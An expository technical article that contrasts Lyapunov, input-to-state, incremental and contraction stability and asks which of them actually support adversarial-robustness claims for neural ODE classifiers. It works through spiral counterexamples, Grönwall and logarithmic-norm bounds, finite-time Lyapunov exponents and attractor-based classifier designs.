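# Lyapunov stability, input-to-state stability and incremental stability in claims about neural network robustness

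## What each kind of stability says, and what robustness asks for

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The layer takes its input as the starting state z(0), solves dz/dt = f(z, t), and returns the state z(T) at a fixed final time T. The function f is a small trained neural network. A neural ODE is therefore the flow map of a learned equation, meaning the function that takes z(0) to z(T).

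*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) reached this design from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input: z_(k+1) = z_k + f(z_k, θ_k), where θ_k is the weights of layer k. Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations, has the same form, moving the state from z to z + h·f(z) over a small time step h. As the number of layers grows and the steps shrink, the stack of layers becomes a differential equation in the limit. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the paper's neural ODE misclassified 0.42% of the test images with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with 0.60 million.

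Layers before the equation usually turn an image into z(0), and layers after it turn z(T) into a score for each class. These layers also make any change of dimension, since the state of a differential equation keeps the same dimension throughout.

Control theory has studied the stability of differential equations for more than a century, and researchers hope to apply its results to neural networks. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) gives the usual argument that a stable system can converge to the correct output despite perturbations in its input. But "stable" has several meanings in this literature, and only some of them concern robustness. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) first calls a network stable if it never multiplies the distance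 between two inputs by more than some constant L, and later uses the word for a property of equilibria. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) uses "stability" for a flow in which distances may grow, but only mildly.

### What robustness asks for

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make an ordinary network switch to a wrong label. Images changed in this way are called adversarial examples. A classifier is robust at an input x, for perturbations of size ε, if every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε receives the same label as x. The definition covers every such x′ because an attacker looks for the worst one, not a typical one.

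To show that a prediction is robust, it is enough to show that every score changes by less than half the margin, which is the gap between the predicted class's score and the next highest score. For the neural ODE, how far the outputs move depends on its amplification, which is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs.

This condition concerns two trajectories, one from the clean input and one from the perturbed input, at a time T that is finite and often short (T = 1 is typical). Where the trajectories would end up after unlimited time does not directly affect the label.

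The choice of norm also matters, because a guarantee in one norm can be much weaker in another. Some attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change (the 2-norm), and others limit the largest change to any single pixel (the infinity-norm). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a change of ε in every pixel has infinity-norm ε and Euclidean length 28ε.

### One trajectory and an equilibrium

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the oldest of these definitions in 1892. They concern an equilibrium, a state z* that does not change over time because f(z*) = 0.

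- **Lyapunov stability.** For every R > 0 there is an r > 0 such that ‖z(0) − z*‖ < r implies ‖z(t) − z*‖ < R for all t ≥ 0. In words: a state that starts near enough to the equilibrium remains near it. The definition sets no minimum for r, which may be a millionth of R.
- **Asymptotic stability.** The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, and z(t) → z* as t → ∞ for every starting state in some neighbourhood of z*. In words: nearby states remain near and eventually settle.
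- **Exponential stability.** There are constants C ≥ 1 and λ > 0 such that ‖z(t) − z*‖ ≤ C·e^(−λt)·‖z(0) − z*‖ for starting states near z*. In words: nearby states settle at a geometric rate, perhaps after an initial overshoot of up to a factor C.

Ehrhardt and colleagues define asymptotic stability as convergence alone. The standard definition also requires that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it, because convergence doesn't guarantee this. In some systems, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, but some that start arbitrarily close to it travel far away first.

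The basin of attraction of z* is the set of all starting states that converge to z*. If the basin is the whole space, the stability is global. A system may have several stable equilibria, each with its own basin, which is appealing for classification.

Nonlinear equations can rarely be solved to check these properties, so Lyapunov used an energy-like function V, now called a Lyapunov function, with V(z*) = 0, V(z) > 0 at every other state in a region around z*, and ∇V(z)·f(z) ≤ 0. The last condition means that V never increases along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts where V = c never reaches a state where V > c, which keeps it near the equilibrium. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at z*, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For dz/dt = −z, the function V(z) = ‖z‖² works, because its rate of change is −2‖z‖².

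Each of these formulas contains one trajectory and one fixed point. They bound the distance between two trajectories only indirectly, since two states that both lie within R of z* lie within 2R of each other. That bound is useful when R is already small at time T. It does not depend on how close the two inputs were to each other, so it cannot show how much the network amplifies the difference between them.

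### Data as a starting state, data as an input

In the neural ODE of Chen and colleagues, the data enter only as the initial state z(0), and the equation has no further input. A model can instead take the form dz/dt = f(z, u), where the data are an input u that acts throughout and the initial state does not depend on the data.

Bullo, Coogan and colleagues discuss the firing-rate network from neuroscience, dx/dt = −x + Φ(Wx + u), in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*. Here x is the activity of n neurons, W contains the strengths of their connections, Φ is an activation function, and u is an external stimulus, which may be derived from the pixels of a picture. The network's output is the equilibrium at which the activity settles. An attacker who alters the picture changes u, which affects the state at every moment. In a standard neural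 ODE, the same attacker changes only the starting point.

Input-to-state stability, or ISS, concerns the model with a continuing input. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989. Its definition relies on two families of functions that let a bound take almost any shape. A class K function γ(r) is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at r = 0. A class KL function β(r, t) behaves like a class K function in r for each fixed t, and decreases to zero as t grows for each fixed r; 2r·e^(−t) is an example. A system is ISS if there are such functions for which

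‖z(t)‖ ≤ β(‖z(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖u‖)

holds for every starting state and every input, where sup ‖u‖ is the largest size the input has reached up to time t. As Ingalls and Sontag, in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems, Incremental Stability, Detectability*, explain, the first term allows a transient that depends on the starting state, and the second bounds the state in the long run by a function of the input. The one-dimensional system dz/dt = −z + u satisfies the definition with β = |z(0)|·e^(−t) and γ = sup |u|.

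Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a stronger condition than stability with zero input. For example, in the system dz/dt = −z + zu, every trajectory decays to zero when u = 0. But with the constant input u = 2, the equation becomes dz/dt = z, and every trajectory except the one at zero grows without limit. The system is not ISS because a bounded input can produce an unbounded state.

If a neural network receives its data as the initial state z(0) and has no input, the γ term vanishes and ISS reduces to global asymptotic stability of the origin. If the data enter as the input u, ISS bounds the size of the state by the size of the picture. A picture and its perturbed copy are both large, so their states can lie anywhere within the bound, even far apart.

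### Two trajectories

Incremental stability compares trajectories with each other. David Angeli gave it its modern form in 2002, although Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, trace the idea back to much earlier German work on forced oscillators. A system is incrementally stable if there is a class KL function β such that any two trajectories x(t) and y(t) satisfy

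‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t).

Incremental stability means that the distance between any two trajectories has a bound that depends on their initial distance and decays to zero over time. If the system has an input, both trajectories receive the same one.

Incremental stability is the right kind of property for robustness because it bounds the distance between two trajectories by β(r, t), where r is their initial distance. The definition doesn't fix a particular β, however. If β(r, t) = 10r·e^(−t), the bound allows the distance at T = 1 to be about 3.7 times its initial value, even though all distances eventually vanish. Whether that is good enough depends on the margin, so a robustness argument must also state how large β is at time T.

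Incremental ISS, which Angeli introduced in the same paper, allows the inputs to differ as well. If x(t) has input u and y(t) has input v, the requirement is

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖u − v‖).

Incremental ISS means that similar inputs produce similar states once the effect of the starting points has faded. For a model that receives its image as the input u, this is the property that applies to adversarial examples. Zamani and Tabuada (2010), in *Backstepping Design for Incremental Stability*, point out that incremental ISS implies incremental stability, but the converse fails in general. If the origin is an equilibrium under zero input, incremental ISS also implies ordinary ISS, because taking y to be the trajectory that stays at the origin reduces the incremental ISS formula to the ISS formula.

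Contraction fixes the shape of the bound. Any two trajectories satisfy

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖

for some rate c > 0. Distances shrink exponentially from the first moment, with no overshoot. Some authors allow a constant C > 1 in front of the exponential, and the difference matters at short times. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, set C = 1 for neural ODEs, which makes the amplification less than 1 at every T > 0. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine made contraction popular in control theory with a paper of 1998. The mathematics is older, and Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, follow it back to work by D. C. Lewis in the 1940s.

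| What the definition compares | Notions | What the formula bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trajectory with a fixed point | Lyapunov, asymptotic and exponential stability | Distance from the state to the equilibrium |
| One trajectory with the size of its input | ISS | Size of the state |
| Two trajectories with each other | Incremental stability, contraction; incremental ISS if the inputs differ | Distance between the two states |

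### The logarithmic norm

Contraction owes much of its popularity to a test that needs neither the solutions nor the location of an equilibrium. For the 2-norm the derivation takes three steps, which Ehrhardt and colleagues set out. The squared distance between two solutions x and y changes at the rate 2⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Suppose a number ν satisfies ⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ ν‖x − y‖² for all pairs of states. Then the squared distance grows at a relative rate of at most 2ν, and integration gives

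‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(νt)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

The best possible ν comes from the Jacobian J of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives, by way of the logarithmic norm. For a square matrix A and a chosen norm, this is

μ(A) = the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above.

The matrix I + hJ is the Jacobian of a single Euler step, or equivalently of a residual layer, with step size h. So μ(J) measures the rate at which a layer with very small h can stretch a small difference. Unlike an ordinary norm, μ(J) can be negative, which means the difference shrinks. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced the quantity independently in the late 1950s.

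In the 2-norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2. In the infinity-norm, μ(A) = max over i of (a_ii + Σ_(j≠i) |a_ij|), the largest row sum after replacing each off-diagonal entry with its absolute value. Aminzare and Sontag prove the general result that if μ(J) ≤ −c at every state in a convex region, then any two solutions that remain in the region approach each other in that norm at rate c.

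Zakwan and colleagues assign the rate ρ to a system if J + Jᵀ lies below −ρ times the identity matrix. This test guarantees a rate of only ρ/2, because the symmetric part of J is half of J + Jᵀ.

The same bound remains useful when ν is positive. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* classifies flows as contractive when ν is negative, as never increasing distances when ν is zero, and as stable when ν is small and positive, which allows mild growth. With ν = 0.3 and T = 1, distances grow by at most 35%. A classifier built on such a flow can still be robust at time T if its margins are large enough to allow for that growth, even if the flow never converges, so this robustness does not require long-run stability.

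Contraction also helps when the data act as a constant input u. Bullo and colleagues state that if the system contracts at rate c for every fixed u, and a change in u alters f by at most ℓ times the size of that change, then the equilibrium moves by at most ℓ/c times the size of the change in u. Faster contraction therefore makes the equilibrium less sensitive to the input.

### Why linear systems mislead

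Most people first learn about stability in linear systems, dz/dt = Az, where these distinctions nearly disappear. The difference of two solutions is itself a solution, so if every solution decays to zero, every difference does too. Convergence to the equilibrium therefore implies that any two trajectories converge to each other. Zamani and Tabuada describe the equivalence of stability and incremental stability in linear systems as well known.

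An input changes little. Suppose every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. Solutions of dz/dt = Az then decay at least as fast as C·e^(−λt) for some constants C and λ, and with an input, dz/dt = Az + Bu, the explicit solution gives

‖z(t)‖ ≤ C·e^(−λt)·‖z(0)‖ + (C·‖B‖/λ)·sup ‖u‖,

which is ISS. Two solutions with inputs u and v differ by a solution with input u − v, so the same line with differences in place of states proves incremental ISS. A single condition on eigenvalues delivers asymptotic, exponential, input-to-state and incremental stability at once. (Plain Lyapunov stability is weaker: a pure rotation has it, and no two of its trajectories ever approach each other.)

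Contraction is a partial exception even here, because it depends on the norm. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y.

Both eigenvalues are −1, so every trajectory eventually decays. But the symmetric part of the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −3, so the logarithmic norm is 1 in the 2-norm. In the infinity-norm it is 3. Two trajectories that start one unit apart in the y direction are about 1.52 units apart at t = 1 and about 0.13 units apart at t = 5.

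If distance is measured with the norm √(x² + 16y²) instead of the ordinary length, the system is contracting, and distances shrink from the start at rate 1/2. Aminzare and Sontag show that a suitable weighted norm of this kind exists for every linear system whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts. But an attacker's budget ε is given in the original norm, and converting the guarantee back to that norm multiplies it by a constant. In this example the constant is 4, so the guarantee becomes 4·e^(−t/2) times the initial distance, or about 2.4 times at t = 1. A control engineer who cares about the long run can ignore the constant. It matters for a classifier whose output is read at t = 1, because the guarantee still allows the initial distance to more than double by then.

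The shortcut through differences fails in a nonlinear system. The difference d = x − y of two solutions obeys dd/dt = A(t)·d, where A(t) is the average of the Jacobian J along the line segment from y(t) to x(t), so A(t) changes as the solutions move. The eigenvalues of J at an equilibrium describe the behaviour near that equilibrium, but not how strongly J stretches differences elsewhere. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* describes one method that linearises a neural ODE and infers global stability from the linear system. Without further assumptions, this inference holds only near the equilibrium, but an image and its perturbed copy may start far from it and separate on the way there.

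## Why reaching the same equilibrium does not keep two trajectories close

A system in the plane is enough to pull Lyapunov stability and incremental stability apart. In polar coordinates, where r is the distance from the origin and θ the angle, let

dr/dt = −r, dθ/dt = 100r².

Every trajectory spirals into the origin, turning faster the farther it is from the origin. In Cartesian coordinates both right-hand sides are cubic polynomials, so nothing below depends on a jump or a corner in f.

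### A spiral that settles and separates

The origin is exponentially stable, and its basin of attraction is the whole plane. With V = r²/2 as the Lyapunov function, dV/dt = r·(dr/dt) = −r² = −2V at every state. The distance to the origin is exactly r(0)·e^(−t), so the exponential bound holds with C = 1 and λ = 1, and there is no overshoot. Because the spiral has no input, this global stability also makes it ISS.

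Now start one trajectory at (1, 0) and another at (1.03, 0). Integrating the angle equation gives

θ(t) = θ(0) + 50·r(0)²·(1 − e^(−2t)).

By t = 0.55 the inner trajectory has turned through 33.4 radians and the outer one through 35.4. The difference of 2.03 radians is about 116 degrees, so the two states, which started 0.03 apart, are now on different sides of the origin and roughly 1.0 apart.

| Time | Distance of the inner trajectory from the origin | Distance between the two trajectories |
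| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

Both trajectories reach the origin, so the distance between them goes to zero, but it drops back below its initial value only at about t = 4.2. A neural ODE with T = 1 would return its output long before that.

The amplification for small perturbations has a simple formula. Move the starting radius from r₀ to r₀ + δ. The later radius changes by e^(−t)·δ. The later angle changes by 100·r₀·(1 − e^(−2t))·δ, and multiplying by the radius r₀·e^(−t) converts this angle into a sideways distance. The two displacements are perpendicular, so at r₀ = 1 Pythagoras gives an amplification of

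e^(−t)·√(1 + (100(1 − e^(−2t)))²).

The term in 1 − e^(−2t) grows as the rotation separates neighbouring trajectories, while e^(−t) shrinks all distances. Their product peaks at t = ½·ln 3 ≈ 0.55, where the amplification is about 38.5. At other starting radii r₀, the peak is close to 38.5·r₀², so it is unbounded over the whole plane.

The Lyapunov function V does not reflect this separation because it depends only on r. Two states with the same r and opposite angles have the same V, and the rotation, which causes all the separation, leaves V unchanged.

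The logarithmic norm does detect it. In axes that point outward and along the circle, the Jacobian J has the rows (−1, −100r²) and (300r², −1). Its symmetric part has −1 on the diagonal and 100r² off it, with eigenvalues −1 ± 100r². The logarithmic norm in the 2-norm is therefore

μ(J) = −1 + 100r²,

which is negative only for r < 0.1. Distances contract inside that small disc, which covers 1% of the area of the unit disc, and some distances grow at every point outside it. A trajectory from r = 1 needs until t = 2.3 to get there.

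The eigenvalues of J itself are −1 ± 173r²·i, so their real part is −1 at every state in the plane. A designer who checked them everywhere, and not just at the equilibrium, would still not detect that two trajectories can move apart.

Suppose a neural network classifier runs this flow until T = 0.55 and assigns one of two labels by the sign of x. Near r = 1, moving the input outward by 0.047 rotates the output by half a circle and flips the label. The two classes therefore form spiral bands about 0.047 wide. For any input there, the robust radius, meaning the largest perturbation size for which the label cannot change, is at most about 0.024.

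### Convergence and incremental stability are independent

The example is a variant of one that Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller constructed in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (2013). They compare incremental stability with a property they call uniform convergence. A system has this property if one solution stays bounded for all past and future time and every other solution approaches it, with a class KL bound on the distance between them. The simplest such solution is a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium.

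In their system, the bounded solution moves around the unit circle. Relative to it, every other trajectory obeys dr/dt = −r and dφ/dt = r² while r > 1. The earlier conference version, *From convergent dynamics to incremental stability* by Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, instead uses a spiral into a fixed equilibrium at the origin.

Their proof uses two starting points on the same ray, at distances √R and √(R + M) from the centre, with M = 2πe/(e − 1) ≈ 9.94. With this M, the two angles differ by exactly half a turn at t = 1/2, so the states are on opposite sides of the centre, (√R + √(R + M))/√e apart. With R = 10,000, the trajectories start 0.05 apart and are 121 apart half a time unit later. As R increases, the initial distance approaches zero and the later distance grows without bound. Incremental stability would require a single number β(0.05, ½) that bounds the distance at t = 1/2 for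 every pair of trajectories starting at most 0.05 apart, and no such number exists.

The same thing can happen in a single layer. Tran and colleagues give a discrete-time map that halves the state's distance from a centre and rotates the state around that centre by an angle, in radians, equal to the original distance. Two points on the same ray, at distances 100 and 100 + π, are about 3.1 apart before the step and about 102 apart after it.

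However, a system can fail to be incrementally stable without ever moving two trajectories further apart. Rüffer and colleagues also discuss dx/dt = −sat(x), where sat(x) is x clipped to [−1, 1]. Every trajectory converges to the origin. But two trajectories that start far out on the same side move inward at the same constant speed, so the distance between them stays the same until one gets within 1 of the origin. This can take arbitrarily long, so no bound that decays with time can hold for all pairs, and the system is not incrementally stable. Still, the distance between trajectories never increases, so a neural ODE with these dynamics would have an amplification of at most 1 at every T, which is usually enough for a robustness argument.

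The converse also fails, because trajectories can approach each other when there is no equilibrium. In the system dx/dt = t − x, the difference d between two solutions obeys dd/dt = −d, so any two trajectories approach each other exponentially at rate 1. All trajectories also approach the line x = t − 1, which grows without bound. Rüffer and colleagues use this system to show that incremental stability does not guarantee a bounded steady state. A classifier doesn't need one, because it reads the state at a finite time. At T = 1, this flow has shrunk every initial perturbation to 37% of its size.

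### The reply from bounded data

A defender of Lyapunov-based designs can reasonably reply that these counterexamples depend on starting points arbitrarily far from the attracting solution, which do not arise from images. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the set of possible images is closed and bounded, and continuous layers map it to a closed and bounded set of starting states.

Rüffer and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that if a system is uniformly convergent on a compact (closed and bounded) set that no trajectory leaves once inside, it is also incrementally stable on that set. A region where V ≤ c, for a Lyapunov function V, is often such a set.

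The proof combines two upper bounds on the distance between the trajectories. Both trajectories approach the same solution, so the triangle inequality bounds the distance between them by twice a quantity that depends on the diameter of the set and decays with time. This bound does not depend on how close together the trajectories started. Grönwall's inequality, which the next subsection derives, gives the second bound, which is the initial distance times a factor that grows with time. The proof uses the smaller bound at each time. The combined bound goes to zero as the initial distance goes to zero and also as time increases, and Rüffer and colleagues build a class KL function from it.

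So the spiral with dθ/dt = 100r² is incrementally stable on the unit disc. It is also exponentially stable, but it still amplifies some perturbations by a factor of 38.5. This is possible because the theorem sets no limit on the size of β.

On the unit disc, each trajectory lies within e^(−t) of the origin, so the distance between two trajectories is at most 2e^(−t). The largest norm of J on the disc is about 300, so the distance is also at most e^(300t) times its initial value. For starting points 0.03 apart, the two bounds cross at t ≈ 0.014, where both equal 1.97. For starting points a millionth apart, they cross at 1.9. The disc is only 2 wide, so the bounds in the proof allow almost any separation.

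The conference paper concludes that problems occur only "far away" from the bounded solution, but how far that is depends on the units. If s = 10r, the spiral's angle equation becomes dθ/dt = s², the equation Rüffer and colleagues used. Their outer region, s > 1, then begins at r = 0.1. A disc of any radius is compact, so knowing that the data lie in a compact set does not tell us whether they lie where trajectories separate.

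Exponential stability permits a stronger reply. For discrete-time systems, Tran and colleagues prove that exponential convergence on a compact invariant set gives exponential incremental stability on it, provided that the map is Lipschitz there. In continuous time, Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad (2019), in *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria*, restate a theorem that seems to remove the difference altogether. If f is smooth enough, every exponentially stable equilibrium has a contraction metric on its whole basin. This is a way of measuring small displacements v, as √(vᵀM(x)v) with a matrix M(x) that varies from place to place, under which neighbouring trajectories always approach each other. Their formula is

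M(x) = ∫₀^∞ Y(τ)ᵀ·C(x(τ))·Y(τ) dτ,

where x(τ) is the trajectory from x, Y(τ) is the Jacobian of the flow map along it, and C(x) is any smooth choice of positive definite matrices. The integral adds up all the future stretching of a displacement, so a direction that will expand later counts as long from the beginning.

An exponentially stable equilibrium can be contracting in a suitable metric, but displacements can still grow in the original norm, as with the linear system in the previous section. With C equal to the identity, the integral for the spiral has a closed form, and in the outward and sideways axes M has the rows (½ + 1667r⁴, 25r²) and (25r², ½). At r = 1 its eigenvalues are about 1,668 and 0.125. A displacement that shrinks in this metric can grow in Euclidean length by a factor of up to the square root of their ratio, about 115. A different C might give a smaller factor, but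 none can bring it below the true amplification of 38.5.

In *Small-gain conditions for exponential incremental stability in feedback interconnections*, Arkhis and Efimov (2025) call a system incrementally exponentially stable if the distance between any two trajectories is at most K·e^(−λt) times their initial distance, with the same K for all pairs. In a weaker version, K may grow with the size of the starting states. The spiral satisfies only the weak version on the whole plane, but it satisfies the strong one on the unit disc with λ = 1 and K of about 100. Their main theorem covers two systems that feed into each other weakly and are each incrementally exponentially stable on the whole space. The combined system keeps the strong property on compact, connected invariant sets, but they prove only the weak version on the whole space. A designer who builds a network from stable blocks therefore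 cannot assume that the blocks' constants also hold for the network.

Theorem 8 also requires all states in the set to approach the same solution, which in classification excludes any set that contains the equilibria of two classes.

### Every finite-time flow has a bound

Over a finite time, no stability assumption is needed to show that amplification is finite. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, so that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all pairs of states. The distance between two solutions then grows at a rate of at most L times itself. Integrating from 0 to T gives the Grönwall bound,

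‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

*Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) states the inequality for neural ODEs in this form. Networks with finite weights and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, so the bound holds for practically every neural ODE, including those that have no equilibrium or only unstable ones. Proving that some finite β exists at time T therefore shows only what is already true of an arbitrary trained network. The open question for real networks is how large the amplification is.

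Some papers treat e^(LT) as the robustness guarantee. *Ortho-ODE* (2023) limits L by using the Cayley transform to keep the weight matrices of f orthogonal. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, L is also at most 1, and the amplification at T = 1 is at most e ≈ 2.7. This limits how far neighbouring curves can separate, but it does not support the paper's claim that bounding L can bring them close together. Since L is positive, e^(LT) is greater than 1, so the inequality cannot show that a distance shrinks, whereas a negative logarithmic norm does.

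*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) still uses the argument. It trains a velocity field that carries a degraded picture to a restored one from time 0 to time 1. In one of its designs, the degraded picture determines the starting state, as in a neural ODE classifier. If the field in that design has Lipschitz constant ρ, then by the Grönwall bound the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^ρ.

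Making the bound small restricts which functions the network can approximate. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) considers networks with a linear layer on each side of the flow. If the designer caps the Lipschitz constant of the flow map at e^δ and also limits the norms of the two outer layers, the networks lose universal approximation, the ability to come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. A composition of maps with limited slopes has a limited slope, so it cannot approximate a steeper function arbitrarily well. Whether this limitation matters for a given task depends on how close together the classes lie.

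Making no attempt to limit L leaves a bound that may be useless. For the spiral at r = 1 and t = 0.55, the methods so far give very different answers:

| Method | Largest growth of a small perturbation |
| --- | --- |
| Exact calculation | 38.5 |
| Exponential incremental stability on the unit disc, 100·e^(−t) | 58 |
| Contraction metric with C equal to the identity | 115 |
| Logarithmic norm, integrated along the trajectory | about 2·10¹⁴ |
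| Grönwall bound with L = 300 | about 5·10⁷¹ |

The logarithmic norm gives such a loose bound here because it uses the growth rate in the worst direction at every instant. In the spiral, that direction is at 45 degrees, halfway between outward and sideways, and a perturbation rotates past it almost immediately. The top rows use the exact solution of the equation, which nobody has for a trained network.

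### Measuring the amplification

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures amplification directly, by following small displacements along one trajectory. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, apply it to neural ODEs. Along the trajectory x(t) from an input x₀, they solve the linear equation

dY/dt = J(x(t))·Y, with Y(0) equal to the identity matrix.

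The solution Y(t) is the Jacobian of the flow map at x₀. Its 2-norm is the amplification of an infinitesimal perturbation in the worst direction, and the maximum exponent is

λ(t, x₀) = (1/t)·ln ‖Y(t)‖.

The amplification at time T is therefore e^(λT). If we solve the neural ODE by Euler's method, Y is a product of matrices I + hJ, one for each step of size h.

The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this quantity as t goes to infinity. For the spiral, the limit is −1 from every starting state, which correctly describes the long run. But the finite-time exponent at r = 1 is 6.6 at t = 0.55 and 3.5 at t = 1, and it turns negative only at about t = 4.6. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly argues that only finite-time exponents make sense for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

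Kuehn and Wöhrer trained neural ODEs on the two-moons data, a standard toy problem whose two classes are interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They used 4,000 training points, T = 10 and Euler steps of 0.1. One model used a single small network for f throughout, and the other used five simpler fields in sequence, each for two time units. They computed the exponent for a grid of inputs. In both models the largest exponents formed a ridge along the decision boundary, because the trained flow pushes the two classes in different directions there. Because the exponents were larger over short initial time windows than over the whole interval, Kuehn and Wöhrer concluded that the early dynamics matter most for sensitivity.

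Their training method penalizes large exponents over an initial window from 0 to T₁, but lowering an exponent below 0.05 doesn't reduce the penalty further. For T₁ = 2, that threshold means growth of about 11%. The zone of uncertain predictions around the decision boundary widened with T₁ = 2 for the single-field model and T₁ = 6 for the five-field model, and the single-field model kept its accuracy. When the penalty covered the whole interval up to T = 10, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the classification hardly changed because the linear layer after the flow compensated by becoming more sensitive.

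Halving every distance in the flow and doubling the weights after it makes the exponents smaller but leaves the classifier and its adversarial examples unchanged. A flow's amplification is therefore informative about robustness only when considered together with the layers that turn its output into scores.

The successful variant is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Kuehn and Wöhrer present the wider zone of uncertainty as the gain in robustness, but they don't report accuracy under attack. A wider zone makes confident mistakes rarer, which is their stated aim, but it does not necessarily move the decision boundary, where the predicted probability crosses one half, further from the data. They leave images to future work.

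It is also uncertain how widely the link between large exponents and decision boundaries holds. Storm and colleagues had already found ridges of large exponents between classes in fully connected networks, according to the summary in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove that the ridge depends on the training loss. For two classes with round Gaussian distributions of equal width, a network that minimises squared error, the loss that Kuehn and Wöhrer used, learns a score that is steepest at the boundary. A network that minimises cross-entropy, the more common choice for classifiers, learns the same boundary, but its score is equally steep everywhere, so there is no ridge. With three classes, and with sensitivity measured on the output probabilities, part of the boundary can even be a local minimum of sensitivity.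 This happens near the point where all three classes meet, where the two leading classes each have a probability between 1/3 and about 0.38.

Panahi and colleagues also separate the stretching that affects the score from the stretching that the final layer discards. In one of their examples, the hidden state has two coordinates and the score depends on only one. At the decision boundary, the total stretching is 1.01, and nearly all of it affects the score. One unit away, the total is 2.04, but the part that affects the score is only 0.42. Someone who mapped the exponents of the hidden state would therefore expect the score to be more sensitive away from the boundary, when it is more sensitive at the boundary.

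Their own fine-tuning method does nearly the opposite of Kuehn and Wöhrer's approach. It concentrates the stretching at the boundary, where the classes have to separate, and reduces it elsewhere. On two-moons data, the share of test points with more hidden stretching than the nearest boundary point fell from 19.2% to 0.12%, with almost no change in accuracy. Which approach gives larger robust radii depends on the distance between the boundary and the data, which the exponents do not measure.

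The distance to the boundary can be estimated from the score and its gradient. Panahi and colleagues define the linear robustness radius as the absolute value of the score divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the input, which would be the exact distance if the score were a linear function. In the spiral, this estimate can be far too large. Take an input at r = 1 whose state at T = 0.55 lies on the positive x-axis, and let the score be x. The score is 0.58, and its gradient also has length 0.58, because the strong sideways stretching is at right angles to the x-axis and has no first-order effect on x. The formula therefore gives a radius of 1.0, but moving the input outward by 0.023 turns the output through a quarter of a circle, to the point where the label changes.

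## The case for giving each class its own stable equilibrium

A flow's amplification matters less if the classifier only has to identify which equilibrium the state is approaching. Suppose each class c has its own asymptotically stable equilibrium z_c, and the layers after the flow assign label c to every state within some distance δ of z_c. If an image and all its perturbed copies give starting states in the basin of z_c, all these states end up within δ of z_c. For large enough T, the image and its copies therefore all receive label c, however far apart their trajectories move on the way.

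A single T is enough for all the perturbed copies. Perturbations of size at most ε form a closed and bounded set, and continuous layers map it to a closed and bounded set of starting states. Each starting state gets close to z_c after some finite time and stays there, and that time also works for all starting states near enough to that one. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the whole set, so T can be the longest of their times.

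This argument can hold even when some perturbations grow a lot. The spiral in the previous section amplifies some perturbations by a factor of 38.5, but by T = 3 every trajectory from the unit disc lies within 0.05 of the origin. A classifier that gave one label to all points within 0.05 of the origin would be robust for every input in the unit disc.

The alternative, keeping every pair of trajectories close, also fails for classification, because two inputs on either side of a basin boundary end at different equilibria, however close together they start. Defending this position therefore requires showing only that the perturbed states lie in the right basin and that T is large enough.

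Marino, Buffoni and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)*, built the most literal version. Their state has one coordinate per pixel, and the image itself is the starting state. It follows the equation

dx/dt = −∇V(x) + βAx, with V(x) = γ·Σ(x_i² − a²)².

The first term pulls each pixel towards +a or −a, and the matrix A couples the pixels. Each class has a chosen pattern of +a and −a values, and A is constructed to map each pattern to zero. Both terms are then zero at the pattern, so it is an equilibrium. Linearising the equation there shows that small perturbations decay if every eigenvalue λ of A satisfies λ < 8a²γ/β. Training keeps the eigenvalues below this limit while adjusting A so that each training image ends at the pattern of its class.

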